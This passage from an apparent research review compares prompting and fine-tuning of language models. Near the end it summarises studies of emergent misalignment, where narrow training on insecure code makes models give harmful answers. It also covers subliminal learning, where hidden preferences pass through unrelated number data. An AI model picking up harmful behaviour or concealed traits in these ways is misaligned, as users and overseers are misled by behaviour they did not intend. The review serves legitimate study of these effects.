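Ordinary styles and personas are far more familiar to a base model than Kalamang. The personas in the questionnaire experiments reached almost 100%, so a prompt can clearly produce them. The long, well-organised answers in SkillMix resemble text that is common in any base model's training data. Solving an unfamiliar mathematics problem, however, may require a skill that the base model has only in part. Training could strengthen that skill, whereas a prompt can only use it as it is. This would fit the large gap in mathematics between the prompted Llama and its instruct version.

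Random demonstrations also probably hadn't reached the limit of what a prompt can do. Zhao and colleagues' greedy search suggests that well-chosen demonstrations can do more, even if some of the gain came from fitting to the benchmark, and soft prompts should be able to do more still. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a soft prompt on a large set of examples instead of listing them all.

Training a soft prompt on all 4,000 SkillMix examples, with Llama's weights fixed, would help to locate the limit. Researchers could then compare its MT-Bench scores with those of the fine-tuned model. If the scores were about the same, the fixed weights would be capable of the better replies, and the plateau would come from how little demonstrations in words can convey. A lower score for the soft prompt would be harder to interpret, because gradient descent may have failed to find the best vectors.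 Repeating the training with longer soft prompts and different starting points would make such a failure less likely.

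## What changes when the same demonstrations are trained into the weights

Fine-tuning lets the weights change, but it also differs from prompting in several other ways. It can go over each demonstration many times, take as many gradient steps as the budget allows, use more demonstrations than any context window holds, and alter the matrices that determine what each token attends to. Any of these differences might explain why the fine-tuned models of Zhao and colleagues kept improving after prompting had levelled off.

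In the Mistral results, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well with up to 50 demonstrations, although fine-tuning had taken up to about 40 gradient steps. At that size, repeated passes over the examples and weight updates evidently brought no benefit by themselves. Fine-tuning's later gains came with both more demonstrations and longer training, and the published curves can't separate the two. But an experiment that trains a model on exactly the examples in its prompt can show whether the model misses any useful information when it only reads them.

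### Training on the examples already in the prompt

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Test-time training briefly trains a model on the examples for one task just before it answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten solved examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning and language tasks.

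Each training prompt held back one of the ten examples as the question and showed the other nine as demonstrations, in 40 shuffled orders. Training changed only a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the weights, and each task had its own. The model then answered new questions with the examples still in its prompt. The table compares this with simpler uses of the same ten examples.

| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy |
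|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| In the prompt, no training | 50.5% |
| Training on each question and answer separately | 51.5% |
| Training on one practice prompt, without shuffling | 55.7% |
| Training on shuffled practice prompts | 57.8% |

The standard errors averaged 0.4 points, so noise can't account for the gain of 7.3 points over prompting. Without shuffling, the gain was still 5.2 points, and in that case the model trained on much the same text that it had otherwise only read. Ten examples fit easily in the context window. So the examples must have contained something useful that the model did not pick up by reading them.

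Training on separate questions and answers, which is how people usually fine-tune, added only one point. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice at using demonstrations rather than answering questions. This agrees with the Mistral results. Part of the improvement may not be specific to the task, because accuracy rose further when the researchers trained a single LoRA on the examples from all 27 tasks.

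The effect varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy rose by at least 5 points on nine of them, with the largest gains on tasks such as closing brackets correctly and picking the funniest misspelling of a name. It fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps more with structured patterns and unfamiliar material than with step-by-step calculation, but they do not settle the cause.

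The larger gains on ARC, a set of visual puzzles with two to seven examples each, are harder to interpret. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on similar puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. But the researchers also trained it on rotated and recoloured copies of the examples, and combined its answers to several versions of each puzzle by voting. In a smaller test, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles without the altered copies. Much of the extra information therefore came from the researchers, who knew that a rotated puzzle follows the same rule.

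*BIG-Bench Hard* scores measure accuracy, and the prompt contained only ten examples, which may have been too few for accuracy to level off. The experiment shows that a model can leave information in its prompt unused, but not that this happens at a plateau. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the experiment with SkillMix answers at 30 and 100 demonstrations, where prompted scores are already flat.

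*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the effect. It studies one-layer transformers with linear attention and finds that a single training step on the demonstrations significantly improves in-context learning. If a prompt works like a small, fixed number of gradient steps, it makes sense that an extra step would help. But the proof relies on the same simplifications as the gradient-step account.

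### Training the model to read differently

Training on demonstrations may help by changing what the model attends to. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by training only the matrices that compute attention queries. The model reads a long text and stores the key and value of every token. It then takes 32 gradient steps, each on a random stretch of 128 tokens from that text, before answering a question about it. Since the stored keys and values never change, any improvement must come from attending to the same tokens differently.

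A small example shows how a step can redirect attention. Suppose a head should find one token with the key (1, 0) among three others with the key (0, 1), and its query is (1, 1). All four scores are 1, so each token gets 25% of the attention. If the loss is −log of the right token's attention weight, a gradient step moves the query towards that token's key and away from the average key, which is (0.25, 0.75). Leaving out the usual scaling, a step of size 1 gives

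new query = (1, 1) + (1, 0) − (0.25, 0.75) = (1.75, 0.25)

The right token now scores 1.75 and the others each score 0.25, which raises the right token's share of attention to 60%. Extra text in the prompt can't do this within a single layer.

In Qwen3-4B, this training raised average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two collections of long-text tasks. On questions about long dialogues, for example, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 43.6%. Letting the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning took a similar amount of computation but helped less. The training had a much smaller benefit for summaries, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that better attention helps little when the hard part is writing the answer rather than finding the information.

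If that is right, retraining the queries should help more when a model has to find one matching bank message among thousands than when it has to keep a polite tone. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adds that such training works only when the chosen passages contain useful evidence, and has the model select them. Selection should matter less for a prompt full of demonstrations in one style, where almost any passage shows the style.

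### Copying a prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) collected a prompted model's replies to a range of questions. They then trained a LoRA to minimize the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the prompt. Unlike test-time training, this method aims only to reproduce what the prompt already does, so a perfect copy would plateau at the same level as the prompt.

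Bhargava and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the effect of a prompt that told it to be sad. The negative tone of its replies rose smoothly during training until it reached the prompted level, and stopping early produced a moderately sad model. For a range of other instructions, the trained model came within 8% of the prompted one on new questions. When they trained in prompts that contained worked examples, accuracy without the prompt was within 1.4% of accuracy with it on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

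They then gave the trained model the original prompt again. On instruction-following tasks, it often did better than the original model had with that prompt. They repeated the cycle, each time training the model towards its own current behaviour with the prompt, and accuracy on these tasks improved by 15% to 40% over the original prompted model. They describe these results as preliminary, and their prompts were instructions, not demonstrations.

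This could happen, for example, if a behaviour starts at log-odds of −3 and the prompt always adds 2.

| Stage | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | −3 | 5% |
| Original model with the prompt | −1 | 27% |
| After training to match, no prompt | −1 | 27% |
| Trained model with the prompt | 1 | 73% |
| After a second round, with the prompt | 3 | 95% |

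No stage adds new demonstrations or instructions. So when a trained model shows a behaviour more strongly than it did when prompted, training may have amplified what the model had already taken from the prompt, rather than drawing on unused information in it. The result also shows that the network could produce a stronger form of the behaviour than the prompt elicited.

A more recent method has the model learn from its own mistakes. In Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the model writes replies without the prompt, and training moves the probability of each token towards what a frozen copy with the prompt would have given. The prompts held either lessons that a model had written down from its earlier attempts or an instruction that other researchers had optimised for the task. These are some of the results, in per cent:

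| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Ordinary distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake (a grid game) | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The trained models did better than the prompted ones they were imitating. They had no correct answers to learn from, but they practised on a large set of training questions, with 50 steps of 128 replies each. They may have done better because a long prompt helps on some questions and distracts on others, while training over thousands of replies keeps what helps consistently. The prompted models never saw the practice questions, so this isn't a comparison of reading and training on the same material.

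Copying a prompt into the weights can also be incomplete. *When Context Returns* (2026) trained models in 14 set-ups and then gave them the original prompt again. This should have made no difference if training had fully reproduced the prompt's effect. In some set-ups the prompt still helped, and in others it caused errors on questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

### How much more data helps

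Training on a few dozen demonstrations can match a prompt, and some kinds of training can beat it, but the gap is largest when the training set is much bigger than any useful prompt. Hu and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning, using solved mathematics problems as examples. Three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. They recommend prompting when examples are scarce and fine-tuning when they are plentiful.

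The starting ratio of roughly 1,700 to one is even less favourable to fine-tuning than the 70 to 100 to one for Llama in instruction following. Fine-tuning eventually leads partly because training improved its score and partly because long prompts lowered the in-context score. The gap would have been smaller if the in-context score had stayed at its best.

Fine-tuning has diminishing returns too. On Shen and colleagues' news-topic task, it gained 27 points between eight and 512 examples, an average of 4.5 points per doubling. If each doubling added the same amount, the last one took 256 more examples to add what the first added with eight. In Agarwal and colleagues' translation tests, fine-tuning improved faster than prompting on Kurdish but not on Bemba.

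The best-known argument that a small training set is enough comes from LIMA, a model Meta researchers fine-tuned in 2023 on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs fine-tuning mostly to learn what kind of answer to give. Taken literally, this implies that fine-tuning for style should plateau too, though later than prompting.

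Zhao and colleagues' scores were still rising beyond 1,000 examples, but this contradicts LIMA less directly than it seems to. Their examples were chosen at random, and careful selection had greatly reduced the number of demonstrations a prompt needed. A model might also learn the manner of a good answer from the first thousand examples and then improve slowly at content, which would appear as one rising curve in a judge's overall scores. So the claim that fine-tuning doesn't plateau is too strong.

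Training also takes less compute than prompting for large sets of demonstrations. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) points out that the compute needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, so doubling a very long prompt can quadruple the compute, whereas the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the amount of data.

### The same examples can teach different things

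Even when prompting and fine-tuning reach the same score, the model may have learned something different from each. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each with a meaningless label, "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs as points, a straight line separates the labels. They used the same examples in the same order for both methods, up to 200 per label, and tested the model on every possible pair.

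With up to 400 examples, the prompted and fine-tuned models learned at similar speed and had similar accuracy throughout, even though only fine-tuning could change the weights. But the prompted model tended to extend a label along the row or column of an example it had seen, and to fall back on judging by which number was larger. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label regardless of the numbers, as if completing the pattern. The fine-tuned model had a weaker tendency to compare the numbers and was more confident in its answers.

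After fine-tuning, the activations for the two labels collapsed into two opposite directions by the middle layers. A LoRA caused a milder collapse than full fine-tuning. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the activations still reflected the details of each input. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning suppresses features that don't matter for the task, which could explain why it sometimes generalises less well from few examples.

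Other work finds a clearer advantage for prompting. Confavreux and colleagues summarise *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) as showing that in-context learning can generalise better than fine-tuning on a range of tasks, although fine-tuning catches up in some settings with regularisation and an expanded training set. They also cite a 2024 study in which prompting did better on tasks with implicit patterns, even when fine-tuning had more data. Mosbach and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks. A fine-tuned model that scores higher on requests like its training examples may therefore not behave better on very different ones.

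### How far a trained behaviour spreads

The best evidence on how training spreads a behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues also caused this in Gemini by putting demonstrations in its prompt. They describe earlier work that attributes the prompted version to a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

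Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied which prompts draw harmful replies after training. Before training a model, they recorded its activations on the training prompts and on many new ones, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, the prompts closest to that average drew the most harmful replies. For four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

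The format of the examples mattered too. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code but kept its content, the resulting model gave fewer harmful answers to ordinary questions. Across the datasets they reformatted, this change roughly halved the effect.

For comparison, the researchers put eight harmful question-and-answer pairs in the prompts of the original models. The replies were less harmful on average, at 17.5 on a scale of 100 compared with 27.7 after training, and the correlation with distance was +0.43. This is a poor test of whether the two methods spread behaviour differently, because the demonstrations were harmful answers to general questions but distance was still measured from insecure code. Prompted behaviour might also fade with distance if that distance were measured from its own demonstrations.

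The result for training alone still suggests why large training sets help. If an ordinary, harmless style spreads in the same way, each demonstration strengthens it most for similar requests. Thousands of varied demonstrations would then cover many more kinds of request than 50 do, and average scores would rise gradually. To check this, researchers could fine-tune a model on a narrow set of requests and test it on progressively less similar ones.

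### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can even pass a preference from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. This is called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, trained another copy on 10,000 of the sequences, and asked the trained copy for its favourite animal. When the animal was a wolf, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

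The same numbers in a prompt could not work in quite the same way. Qwen's default system prompt begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. For cats and eagles, the researchers found that most of the effect came from what the changed weights did at the word "Qwen". When they switched off the weight changes only at that word, the preference almost disappeared. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so number sequences that come after the system prompt can't affect how the model processes that word.

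This difference between training and prompting is real but fragile. The share of replies that mentioned wolves fell to 10.3% with a LoRA of rank 512 instead of 32, and to 12.9% when the system prompt was left out of the test. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer of animal preferences in all eight of its new training tasks, so the effect isn't limited to numbers.

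*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the effect as training that teaches the second model a steering vector. Consistent with this, Nief and colleagues found that a single direction of the weight change accounted for most of the preference at LoRA ranks below 64. If this description is right, even 10,000 examples can leave a model with little more than one added direction, much like the summary a prompt may create.

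Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain why fine-tuning on SkillMix keeps helping. In the subliminal learning experiments, one copy of a model wrote the data and another learned from it, whereas GPT-4-Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers used to train Llama and Mistral. Those answers also openly show the desired behaviour.

### Side effects of training

A change to the weights affects every later conversation, whereas a prompt can be removed to restore the original model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved examples made them behave worse in a related area, in all three pairs of areas it tested. The harm was mostly confined to the related area, so a general safety test might not reveal it. In one exception, safety training also raised the rate of bad answers about privacy to 13% in Llama-3.2-3B.

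Fine-tuning can also make a model forget earlier skills, though the distillation methods seem to cause less forgetting. When Bhargava and colleagues trained a prompt for one benchmark into a model, its accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%. Ye and colleagues tested how well their Frozen Lake models followed unrelated instructions. The score fell from 67.3% to 65.1% after ordinary distillation, but only to 67.1% with their own method.

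*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) links forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. On requests to use software tools, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstrations moved it by a KL divergence of 1.26 nats, while putting a demonstration in the prompt moved it by only 0.68. The model chose the right tool every time with the demonstration and 42% of the time without it. However, each demonstration was a correct response to the request being tested, so this score is little evidence of how well the model learns from other examples.

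The researchers used the model with a demonstration in its prompt as a teacher for the same model without one. The unprompted model wrote its own reply to each training request, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's. This produced higher accuracy on new skills than ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The researchers also taught one model three skills, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as it started learning the next, but with the prompted model as its teacher, it retained all three.
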